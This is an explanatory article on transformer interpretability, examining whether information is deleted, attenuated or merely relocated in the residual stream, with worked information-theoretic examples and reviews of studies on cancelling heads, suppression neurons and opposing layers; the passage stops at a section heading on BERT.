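# Testing whether information is truly removed from a transformer's residual stream

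## The residual stream and what it means to remove information from it

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. The residual stream is the running total at one position in the text, and it serves as the working state that the model carries from layer to layer.

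Information about the text can become hard to read from the residual stream, small in magnitude, or irrelevant to everything the model does next, and still be fully recoverable from the same numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, have found that some facts about the text are easy to read from the residual stream in early layers and hard to read in later ones. They have also found components that seem to subtract what earlier components added. The model may be deleting information it no longer needs in some of these cases, but neither finding is enough to show this.

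### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. The model then applies a series of layers with the same structure, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Each layer has an attention block followed by a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

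The attention block holds a number of attention heads that work in parallel. At position $i$ a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, according to how well the vectors at the two positions match under a learned comparison. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then adds to the vector at position $i$ the sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

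where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ a learned matrix. Nothing else in a standard transformer carries information from one position to another. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

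Write $x_l$ for the vector at one position as it enters layer $l$, and $w_l$ for everything that layer's heads and MLP add to it. Then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + w_l , \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_L = x_0 + w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_{L-1}.$$

The term "residual stream" for this sum comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Components read from it by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding a vector. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single head typically works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without affecting each other's output. What a component writes stays in the sum until another component removes it.

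Each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, and the normalization leaves the stream itself unchanged. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, only divides by the root mean square of the entries.

The final state of the residual stream is a sum, but later terms in that sum depend on earlier ones. The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives the example of adding a vector $v$ to the stream at some middle layer. The final state will not be the old sum plus $v$, because every later layer computes its own term from a changed input, through nonlinear functions, and the attention heads also draw on other positions. The size of a component's term in the sum and the component's effect on the output are therefore different quantities, and a researcher has to measure them separately.

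Most language models still use the plain sum, according to *DepthBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect layers, but some large models of 2026 do not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, object that the plain sum gives every layer's output a fixed weight of one, so that the total grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. They let each layer choose its own weights instead. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $l$ becomes

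$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i ,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the stored outputs of earlier layers, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to one. Kimi (2026) built K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on this scheme; Kimi's model card lists 93 layers. In such a model an early output can all but vanish from the input to one layer and return in the input to the next, although no component has subtracted or restored anything.

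*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes another route and runs several streams side by side at each position, with the update

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The rows of $X_l$ are the streams, $F_l$ is the layer, and $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ are small matrices that depend in part on the input. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and each of its rows and columns sums to one, so multiplying by $B_l$ replaces each stream with a weighted average of the streams. This can preserve or shrink the differences between streams but cannot enlarge them. If $B_l$ replaced two streams with their average, whatever distinguished them would be gone from the carried-over state, even though no component had written its negative to cancel it. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that DeepSeek's design makes the residual path wider, while Kimi's connects it across layers.

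### Removal by subtraction

If the residual stream is a plain sum, a component can only add to it, so a later component must write $-v$ to remove a vector $v$ that an early head wrote.

Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some components remove information from the residual stream, and called this memory management. They argued that space in the stream is scarce. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the later layers contain as many again. A component that clears out old content should therefore be useful. Their evidence, which they described only as hints, came from the weights of trained models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights. Some heads attend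 mainly to the token they sit on and have a matrix $W_{OV}$ with large negative eigenvalues, which means that they write back a reversed copy of part of what they read.

Ignoring normalization, suppose a neuron reads along a unit vector $u$, writes along $-u$, and uses the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let $s$ be the stream's component along $u$. When $s$ is positive, the neuron writes $-s\,u$ and the component drops to zero. When $s$ is negative, the neuron writes nothing and the component stays. Removing the component in both cases therefore takes a second neuron that reads along $-u$ and writes along $u$. This fits a caveat that Elhage and colleagues attached to their conjecture, that the same weights could delete information in some cases and leave it in others.

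A single head can remove everything the stream holds in a subspace. If the head attends only to its own position and its matrix is $-P$, where $P$ projects onto that subspace, the stream becomes $x - Px$, which has no component there. If the matrix is $-0.9P$, a tenth of the original component remains.

With normalization back in place, exact subtraction is harder because a component that reads $v$ receives $v$ divided by a number that depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose the component removes $v$ completely when the divisor is 50. On a text where the divisor is 80, it receives a smaller copy of $v$, so it writes a smaller negative copy and removes only five eighths of $v$.

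StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, proposed that models get around this difficulty by drowning old content out. They measured the length of the stream in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and found that between layers 5 and 41 it grows by about 4.5% per layer. Over those 36 layers the growth compounds to a factor of 4.9. A vector that a component wrote at layer 5, and that nobody has touched since, makes up about a fifth of its former share of the stream by layer 41. The two authors had good evidence for the growth and said openly that they had only a guess at its purpose. They were also surprised to see the length fall in places in some models from the research group EleutherAI. The length of a sum obeys

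$$\|x+w\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot w + \|w\|^2 ,$$

which can fall only if the update $w$ points against what is already there. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same point in general form: addition lengthens the stream unless layers write systematically against it. A falling length is therefore a sign of some real subtraction, and the authors of the 2023 post suggested that a model could manage it where the divisor is predictable.

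In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) gave direct evidence of subtraction by documenting a group of heads in a four-layer model that cancel the output of an earlier head. They define erasure in three steps: a component writes a vector, other components read it, and an erasing component also reads it and writes the vector's negative. Before the negative is written, other components may have used the vector and written their results elsewhere in the stream, so cancelling the vector does not necessarily remove the information it encoded.

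### Four claims in one word

A researcher who reports that a feature of the text has been removed from the residual stream may be making any of four claims. For example, the feature might be whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, with the two equally common.

The strongest claim is deletion. It means that no predictor of any kind could recover the feature from the activations in question. Information theory gives this an exact form. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a feature $Y$ measures in bits how uncertain its value is, and for an even choice between singular and plural it is one bit. The mutual information between the feature and a vector $R$ is the drop in that uncertainty once the vector is known:

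$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

Information is deleted when this number is zero. The vectors for singular subjects then have exactly the same distribution as the vectors for plural ones, so no method, however much computation it uses, can guess from a vector whether the subject is singular or plural better than the base rate allows.

A weaker claim concerns a particular set of predictors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the observation that mutual information takes no account of difficulty. An intercepted message in a good cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but it is useless to anyone who cannot. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors and define

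$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the true value $y$ after seeing $x$. The first quantity is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach, and $\varnothing$ stands for a predictor that sees nothing. The difference is V-information, or usable information, which measures how much the vector helps the family's best predictor. The definition requires every family to include predictors that can ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains all possible predictors, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only predictors that turn a weighted sum of the vector's entries into a probability,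 it measures what a linear probe can find. A probe is a predictor that researchers train separately to read a feature from activations.

Attenuation means that the part of the stream that varies with the feature has become smaller but not zero, as with the head that leaves a tenth of it.

The last claim is that the feature has no causal use, meaning that changing its encoding in the stream, for example from singular to plural, does not change the model's output.

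Of these, only deletion implies much about the others. If the mutual information is zero, usable information is zero for every family, and no later part of the model can recover the feature from those activations. The reverse inferences fail, as small examples show. Let $Y$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one.

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independent of $Y$, and $b = aY$. The two numbers agree for plural subjects and differ for singular ones, so together they determine $Y$, and their mutual information with $Y$ is one bit. But $a$ and $b$ each average zero for both plurals and singulars, so no linear probe achieves a lower log loss than a constant fifty-fifty guess, and the linearly usable information is zero. A hard threshold on $a+b$ still classifies 75% of cases correctly, which is a good reason to measure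 in bits rather than accuracy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

An MLP can undo this scrambling with two neurons, one computing the positive part of $a+b$ and the other the positive part of $-(a+b)$. Their sum is $|a+b|$, which is 2 when the numbers agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting one gives $Y$. Once the MLP has written $Y$ into the stream, a linear probe can read it perfectly. Anyone who ran linear probes on both layers and treated their accuracy as a measure of mutual information would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the information and then recovered it.

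In another case, a head writes $Yv$, the next layer copies the value of $Y$ into a new direction $u$, and a third component writes $-Yv$. This cancels the head's own contribution, but the stream still contains the full value of $Y$ along $u$, and the rest of the model can use it.

The stream can also hold $Y$ along a direction to which no later component responds. Every probe then finds $Y$, but changing its value has no effect on the output. Cases with exactly zero effect must be rare, because *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a reading matrix of full rank responds to every direction. In practice, a report that $Y$ has no causal use means that the effect was too small to detect on the texts the researcher tried.

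The large size of a term in the sum is also poor evidence that the model uses it. Janiak and colleagues describe a head whose output seemed to strongly favour the model's predicted word. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it was not passing on information about the prompt.

### A signal that shrinks

Attenuation is the claim that readers most often confuse with deletion, and whether it costs any information depends on noise. Let the feature this time be a continuous quantity, with a Gaussian distribution, which the stream carries along one direction with standard deviation $e$. Let everything else along that direction act as independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The mutual information between the feature and the noisy reading is

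$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{0.01}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

At $e = 1$ this comes to about 3.33 bits. At $e = 0.1$, where signal and noise have the same size, it is half a bit. At $e = 0.01$ it is about 0.007 bits, so the feature is gone for nearly every purpose, although some information remains. A yes-or-no feature is also hard to recover at this scale. If its two values are $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ under the same noise, the best possible guess is right about 54% of the time.

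Without noise, shrinking alone removes no information. The reading is $e$ times a known shape, so any predictor can divide by $e$ and fully decode the feature, whether $e$ is 1 or a millionth.

The amount of information that survives therefore depends on whether the noise enters before or after the head acts. If the noise is already present when a head of the $-0.9P$ type acts, signal and noise shrink by the same factor and all 3.33 bits survive. If the head first cuts the signal to a tenth and later layers then write unrelated content along the same direction, bringing the noise back to 0.1, only half a bit is left. Normalization cannot restore the lost information, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. Information can also be lost while the signal stays unchanged, as the growth of the stream in GPT-2 XL illustrates. If the noise along the signal's direction grew in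 proportion to the stream's length between layers 5 and 41, a signal that started with 3.33 bits would end with about 1.2.

A more flexible probe does no better in this example, because the linear predictor is already the best one for a Gaussian signal under Gaussian noise. With the scrambled pair $a$ and $b$, by contrast, a small neural network finds a full bit of information that the linear probe misses.

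The noise in the formula is the other content of the stream, which varies from text to text and which the probe cannot separate from the signal. The forward pass itself is deterministic, so the same text gives the same vectors every time, up to small numerical differences between machines. A better probe might predict the other content from the remaining dimensions and subtract it, which would reduce the noise. Rounding sets a limit that no probe can get past, and a theory that treats activations as exact real numbers leaves it out. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to an entry equal to 1 changes nothing.

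### Layers, positions and readers

A rule from information theory limits what computation can do to mutual information. The data-processing inequality states that for any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Processing $X$ cannot add information about $Y$ that $X$ did not contain. The vectors at one layer, taken together, are a function of all the vectors at the previous layer, so their joint mutual information with any feature of the text cannot increase from layer to layer. In a left-to-right model, the same is true of the vectors at all positions up to any given one, because later positions don't affect them.

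This gives an easy test of some deletion claims. If any probe recovers a feature from the full set of positions after layer 20, then the full set of positions after layer 10 also contained it, no matter how many probes failed there.

The rule does not apply to usable information, which Xu and colleagues consider one advantage of their definition. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it makes the message far more useful to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Similarly, the two neurons that computed $|a+b|$ added no mutual information but made the existing information more usable by a linear probe.

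The rule also doesn't apply to a single position on its own, because attention brings in information from other positions. This is clearest at the first layer. An embedding depends only on its own token, so it holds no information about the rest of the sentence beyond what one word lets a reader guess about its neighbours. After one attention block, the vector at the same position can hold a great deal about the words before it. Late in the model, the vector at a verb may likewise lose all trace of whether the subject was plural, and a head may copy that information back from the subject's position a layer later. Information can also be spread across positions. If the number $a$ from the earlier example is stored at the second token and $b$ at the sixth, neither vector alone holds anything about the subject, but the two together hold the full bit.

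A claim that information has been removed must specify a layer, a set of positions and a reader. "The model has dropped the subject's number by layer 20" specifies only the layer. "No linear probe on the verb's vector after layer 20 beats a constant guess" specifies all three. It can be tested, and it may be true even if a head in layer 21 uses the feature.

There is an argument that a probe of unlimited power will always find the information still there. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made it in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for BERT, a transformer that builds a vector for each word from the whole sentence around it. They assumed that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector, which is plausible because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. The vectors then determine the sentence, so by the data-processing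 inequality they hold as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Later work proves a version of this for language models' hidden states. Taken literally, the assumption also rules out deletion at single positions, since one vector would be enough to identify its whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues called their theorem cynical in a sense and concluded that the field should instead study how easily information can be extracted. They also stated that they ignored the limited precision of real activations.

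The same paper explains why experiments have trouble establishing absence. A probe $q$ that predicts a feature $T$ from a vector $R$ with average log loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ shows that

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

and the gap between the two sides is exactly the average divergence of the probe's predictions from the true probabilities. A probe that succeeds on fresh data thus demonstrates that the information is there. A probe that fails may simply be a poor probe. Other researchers prefer weak probes, on the ground that a strong one might learn the task by itself and get credit for structure that the vector lacks. For questions about deletion that worry has little force, because no probe, however strong, can predict a feature on fresh data from vectors that are independent of it. It has more force when the question is how conveniently the model has laid the information out.

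Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how far a probe can fall short. They trained neural-network probes to find parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's vectors and once from those of fastText, a simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They assume that BERT's vector determines the word, so it must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. The English results agree with this, with 0.23 bits of uncertainty remaining for BERT and 0.39 for fastText. In Turkish the order is reversed, with 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. It is also reversed in five other languages, though the difference in Telugu is very small. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these reversals to finite training data. An apparent loss of a tenth of a bit between two layers could have the same cause.

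In image networks too, how much information can be recovered from a layer depends on the decoder. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of nine networks, the share of the variance that a linear decoder could recover fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Where a layer had a real bottleneck, nonlinear decoders recovered more as they were made wider, so the researchers treat their numbers as lower bounds that depend as much on the decoder as on the layer.

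## Components that subtract what earlier components wrote

In theory, a transformer layer can cancel an earlier write exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) needed this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* for proofs about looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Anything the block leaves in the stream on one pass remains there on the next and can disrupt the computation, so their construction must reset its intermediate results to zero.

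Merrill and Sabharwal's first lemma on clearing concerns a vector $\phi$ of length one in its own set of coordinates. An MLP reads $\phi$ and writes $-\phi$ to the same coordinates, which then hold zero. Because the divisor in normalization varies, they use a learned mask that first sets all the other coordinates to zero. The divisor then depends only on the length of $\phi$, which is fixed, so a constant factor undoes it. Standard models have no such mask, so the lemma shows that exact cancellation is possible but not whether training ever produces it.

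A second lemma handles vectors of any length. One layer computes $\delta$ from the stream $h$ and writes it to blank coordinates. A later layer repeats the computation on $h$ with the output negated, which adds $-\delta$ and returns the stream to $h$. This works only because $h$ is still available. Since $\delta$ is a function of $h$, the cancellation loses no information when all positions are counted together. The first lemma's construction, however, can actually delete information, provided that no other coordinate or position holds a copy of $\phi$.

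### Six heads in GELU-4L

The clearest case in a trained model is still the one that Janiak and colleagues found in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They searched for outputs that disappear, using a quantity they call the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

Let $b$ be the output of some component and $a$ the stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if the projection of $a$ onto $b$ is exactly $b$, and 0 if $a$ is orthogonal to $b$. If $a$ is instead the output of a second component, a negative ratio means that part of this output points in the opposite direction to $b$.

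On 300 samples of the model's training text, one head in the first layer, L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero), stood out. The ratio rises to about 1 when L0H2 writes, stays close to 1 until the end of layer 1, and falls to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that block subtract what L0H2 wrote. Their summed output has a median ratio of −0.907, so in the median case they cancel 90.7% of L0H2's output. The middle half of cases ranges from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes subtract more than L0H2 wrote.

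These numbers could also be a coincidence, with the six heads writing the same vector whatever L0H2 does. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output only from the input that the erasing heads use to compute the content they copy (the "values"). The heads attended where they had before, and L0H2's output remained in the stream, but the heads could no longer copy it or its negative. The ratio after the attention block was now 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the cancellation depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in the altered run, which suggests that later components also subtract some of the vector.

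This cancellation can make direct logit attribution, a common method, misleading. The method multiplies one component's output by the unembedding and treats the result as that component's contribution to each token's score, which assumes that the output reaches the end of the model intact. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", L0H2's attribution favours "bottom" over "top", although later heads remove most of the vector it wrote. Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's attribution with that of the later heads' response to it on 30 text samples, using the model's top two candidates at each position. The two had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the response offset about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. An analyst who looks at only L0H2 or only an erasing head sees a large effect, with opposite signs in the two cases.

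### Neurons that write against their own token

GELU-4L is tiny, and Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) provides evidence from the much larger OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each is either exactly zero or active. Some are active almost only for one to five particular tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and "weather" with a space in front. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activity. They counted 5,351 token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model.

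An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. To interpret that vector, Voita and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding, which gives one number per token. The neuron raises the scores of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the scores of those with negative numbers. Earlier work had looked only at the tokens with the highest numbers. Among the tokens with the lowest numbers, Voita and colleagues often found the ones that had triggered the neuron. For example, one layer-5 neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of their own triggers in this way.

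Voita and colleagues concluded that OPT explicitly removes the identity of the current token, but the projection only shows neurons lowering the score for predicting that token next. English text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a neuron that writes against the unembedding direction for "weather" when the current token is "weather" may simply be improving the prediction. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) faced the same ambiguity in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model they studied, and suggested that these neurons may delete old features, rule out bad candidates or adjust the model's confidence.

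A neuron that fires only on "weather" writes something to the residual stream that no other word triggers, and this can itself help identify the word. To erase the token's identity, the write would have to make the vector for "weather" the same as the vectors for other words. A write that adds "patterns" and "conditions" seems more likely to keep them distinct. This is an inference from how the neurons behave, and Voita and colleagues did not test it. Linear probes of token identity, covered in the next section, come closer to testing it.

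Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes a similar event as a relocation. In a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, the bottom two layers erase the input token from the directions that the unembedding reads and store it in other directions. Someone who decoded the residual stream only with the unembedding would conclude that the token had been removed.

Suppressing information can depend on keeping it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, which a model has to list without repeating itself. Models first promote the possible answers and then suppress those already given. Attention can retrieve the earlier answers from their positions in the text, and lowering their scores at the current position does not remove them from those earlier positions.

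### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Later studies of large models have mostly compared whole layers. The usual measure is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems. After a few early layers that mostly reinforce the stream, the cosine is negative through much of the first half of the model. Near the middle it becomes positive, and the second half reinforces the stream. They interpret negative values as erasure but caution that if a layer erases one feature and writes a new one in a perpendicular direction, the new feature does not affect the sign of the cosine. The sign therefore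 can't be used to tell whether a layer removed content or moved it to another direction.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of successive layers. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers tend to partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. It is absent at the start of training, and layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. When the researchers scaled one layer's output up or down before the next layer received it, the opposition rose and fell almost in proportion, so the second layer is responding to the first.

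To find out what the second layer cancels, Patrawala and colleagues approximated it by its Jacobian $J$, the matrix that gives its response to a small change in its input, and took the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of $J$. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer writes back the full negative of a change along that direction. Among the fifty directions that carried most of the first layer's output, many eigenvalues lay near −1 and a smaller group near 0.5. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next cancels the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", the first might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel the first two. They say they did not test this idea.

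Even an eigenvalue of −1 would not establish deletion. For such a direction $u$, the definition implies only that $Ju = -u + w$, where $w$ is perpendicular to $u$. A change $u$ in the input then leaves the layer as $u + Ju = w$. Unless $w$ is zero, the layer has moved the change into another direction.

A month later, *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) raised a more basic objection by testing whether the next layer singles out what the previous layer wrote. The paper compared how strongly each MLP opposes the previous layer's output at the same token and at a different token, whose output there is no reason for that MLP to correct. In all ten gated-MLP models tested, the opposition to the other token's output was slightly stronger. The eigenvalue pattern also appeared for the other token. Along the fifty main directions of the same token's output, 37% of eigenvalues were below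 −0.75, compared with 41% for the other token's output.

Their explanation lies in the activation function. In a gated MLP, a neuron with input vector $z$ writes

$$\varphi(g\cdot z)\,(u\cdot z)\,d ,$$

where $g$, $u$ and $d$ are learned vectors and $\varphi$ is usually a function called SiLU. The factor $\varphi(g\cdot z)$ works as a gate. SiLU is close to zero for negative inputs but dips slightly below it, to −0.278 at the lowest point, so a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple. If $d$ points roughly the same way as $u$, the neuron strengthens the direction it reads when the gate is open and subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, had already described this reversal for single neurons. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at any given token,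 and the small subtractions add up. On average, the next gated MLP writes against a direction by 15% to 46% of its size, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan confirmed this by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually reducing the negative part of the gate function to zero. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. In a control run with the normal function, it ended at −0.170. The change made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, with a loss of 2.888 against 2.723, but it remained a working language model.

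Opposition between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that a model removes particular content. Shrinking all directions equally would lose no information, and the unequal shrinking that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured loses information only where it reduces some combination of directions to zero or below the noise. Their result doesn't rule out targeted removal by individual components, which an average over directions could easily hide. For example, they found no general shrinking in OPT-1.3B, although Voita and colleagues found the token detectors in the same model family. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also note that testing for particular features would require a list of the model's features, which they did not have.

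### Injected vectors fade

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors for concepts such as "origami" or "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model with and without the injection, took the difference between the two streams at each later layer, and projected it onto the injected vector. The projection decays roughly exponentially with depth. The cosine between the two streams also returns towards 1, but this is weaker evidence of removal, because the stream's growing norm would push the cosine towards 1 even if no component changed the injected vector.

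Hahami and colleagues interpret the decay as active recovery from a disturbance. However, the general shrinking in gated MLPs would produce much the same curve without any mechanism for detecting disturbances. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured this shrinking in ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If each layer removed 15% of the vector it received, about a fifth of the original would remain after ten layers. The real process is less regular because attention heads also write along some of the same directions.

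Other experiments by Hahami and colleagues show how much can survive this decay. They injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences and checked whether each attention head shifted its attention towards that sentence. At layer 3, all 32 heads did so every time. In layers 20 to 31, the average success rate was 37%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. As the vector faded at the place of injection, information about its location moved, in another form, to the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer. By layer 20, applying the unembedding to the stream at that position picked the correct sentence 72% of the time.

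In Oskin's model, a vector written to the residual stream before the second layer keeps about 10% of its original direction by the end of the model, while one written in the last third of the model keeps up to 80%.

It is also unclear how closely injected vectors resemble what a model writes itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream vector at an early layer of six models towards various directions, without changing its length, and measured how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations towards a direction that is probably a feature, such as gender or wealth, took effect at smaller angles than rotations towards a mixture of two features. This fits the theory that models damp noise but not their own features. If the theory is right, the speed at which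 an arbitrary vector fades is weak evidence of how long real features last.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes a case where the fading isn't a loss, because a false value faded and the correct one mostly returned. The paper studies diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a noisy draft in steps, and uses probes to estimate from the activations how far the refinement has got. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 6 to make this estimate false, the probes' readings returned almost to normal by the final layers, except when the false value was extreme. The model had presumably worked out the correct value again from the rest of its input.

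### From cancellation to deletion

The six heads in GELU-4L remain the best evidence for targeted subtraction, because the intervention shows that they respond specifically to L0H2's output. The projection ratio cannot support the stronger claim that they delete information, because it measures only length along a single vector.

Suppose a head writes $b = c + Yd$. The vector $c$ has length 10 and is the same for every text, $d$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $c$, and $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the text. If later heads write $-c$, $Yd$ remains in the stream and the ratio drops to $1/101$, or about 0.01. A researcher would report 99% cancellation, but a linear probe could still recover $Y$ as easily as before.

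Something similar may be true of L0H2, the head whose apparent contribution stayed the same on unrelated text while the contributions of four other heads changed sharply. The simplest explanation is that L0H2 writes nearly the same vector whatever the text says. A constant vector carries no information, so cancelling it deletes none. However, the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. It measured L0H2's output only along the few directions that separate pairs of candidate tokens, and the output might vary along others. The replacement texts also had the same number of tokens as the originals, so a vector that depended only on position in the text would have looked constant too.

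If L0H2's output does vary with the text, the remaining 12% matters. The Gaussian signal from the previous section, cut from 1 to 0.12 under unchanged noise, still carries about 0.64 bits, down from 3.33. L0H2's output also stays in the stream at nearly full strength until the end of layer 1, and before then two MLPs and a block of attention heads can read and copy it.

A nonlinear probe trained on the stream after the subtraction would be a much better test, but none of these cancellation studies reports one. Janiak and colleagues used projections and interventions, Voita and colleagues used neuron activity and output weights, and Hahami and colleagues used projections, attention patterns and the unembedding. Patrawala and colleagues used cosines, Jacobians and interventions, as did Dam and Gopalakrishnan.

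A probe needs a feature to predict, and Janiak and colleagues did not establish what L0H2 encodes in GELU-4L. One could instead train a small network to reconstruct L0H2's output from the residual stream after layer 2, and compare its error with that of always guessing the average output. If guessing the average is almost perfect, there was hardly any information to delete. If the network does much better than that, the information survived the cancellation.

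## How readable a token's identity is from layer to layer

Every vector in the residual stream starts as the embedding of its own token, so a probe placed before the first layer can in principle identify the token every time. Later layers change this vector, and some of OPT's neurons suppress the token that triggers them. Probing each layer can show how far into the model the token remains readable.

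Researchers usually use a cross-layer probe study to measure how readable a token's identity is at each layer. They freeze the model, run it on sample text, and train a separate probe on each layer's vectors to predict the token's identity. They then test each probe on new text and plot its accuracy against depth.

When the curve falls, the model may have deleted the token's identity, shrunk it below the level of the surrounding content, or recoded it in a way that a linear probe cannot read, like the scrambled pair $a$ and $b$. Accuracy can also fall when the feature is as easy to read as before, because a probe learns which directions carry the feature in its training data, and the model may use other directions in the test data.

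Accuracy also doesn't measure partial information. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 equally common tokens and a probe narrows the choice to ten equally likely ones. Its accuracy is only 10%, but it has recovered 11.6 of the 15 bits needed to identify the token.

### An early case in BERT

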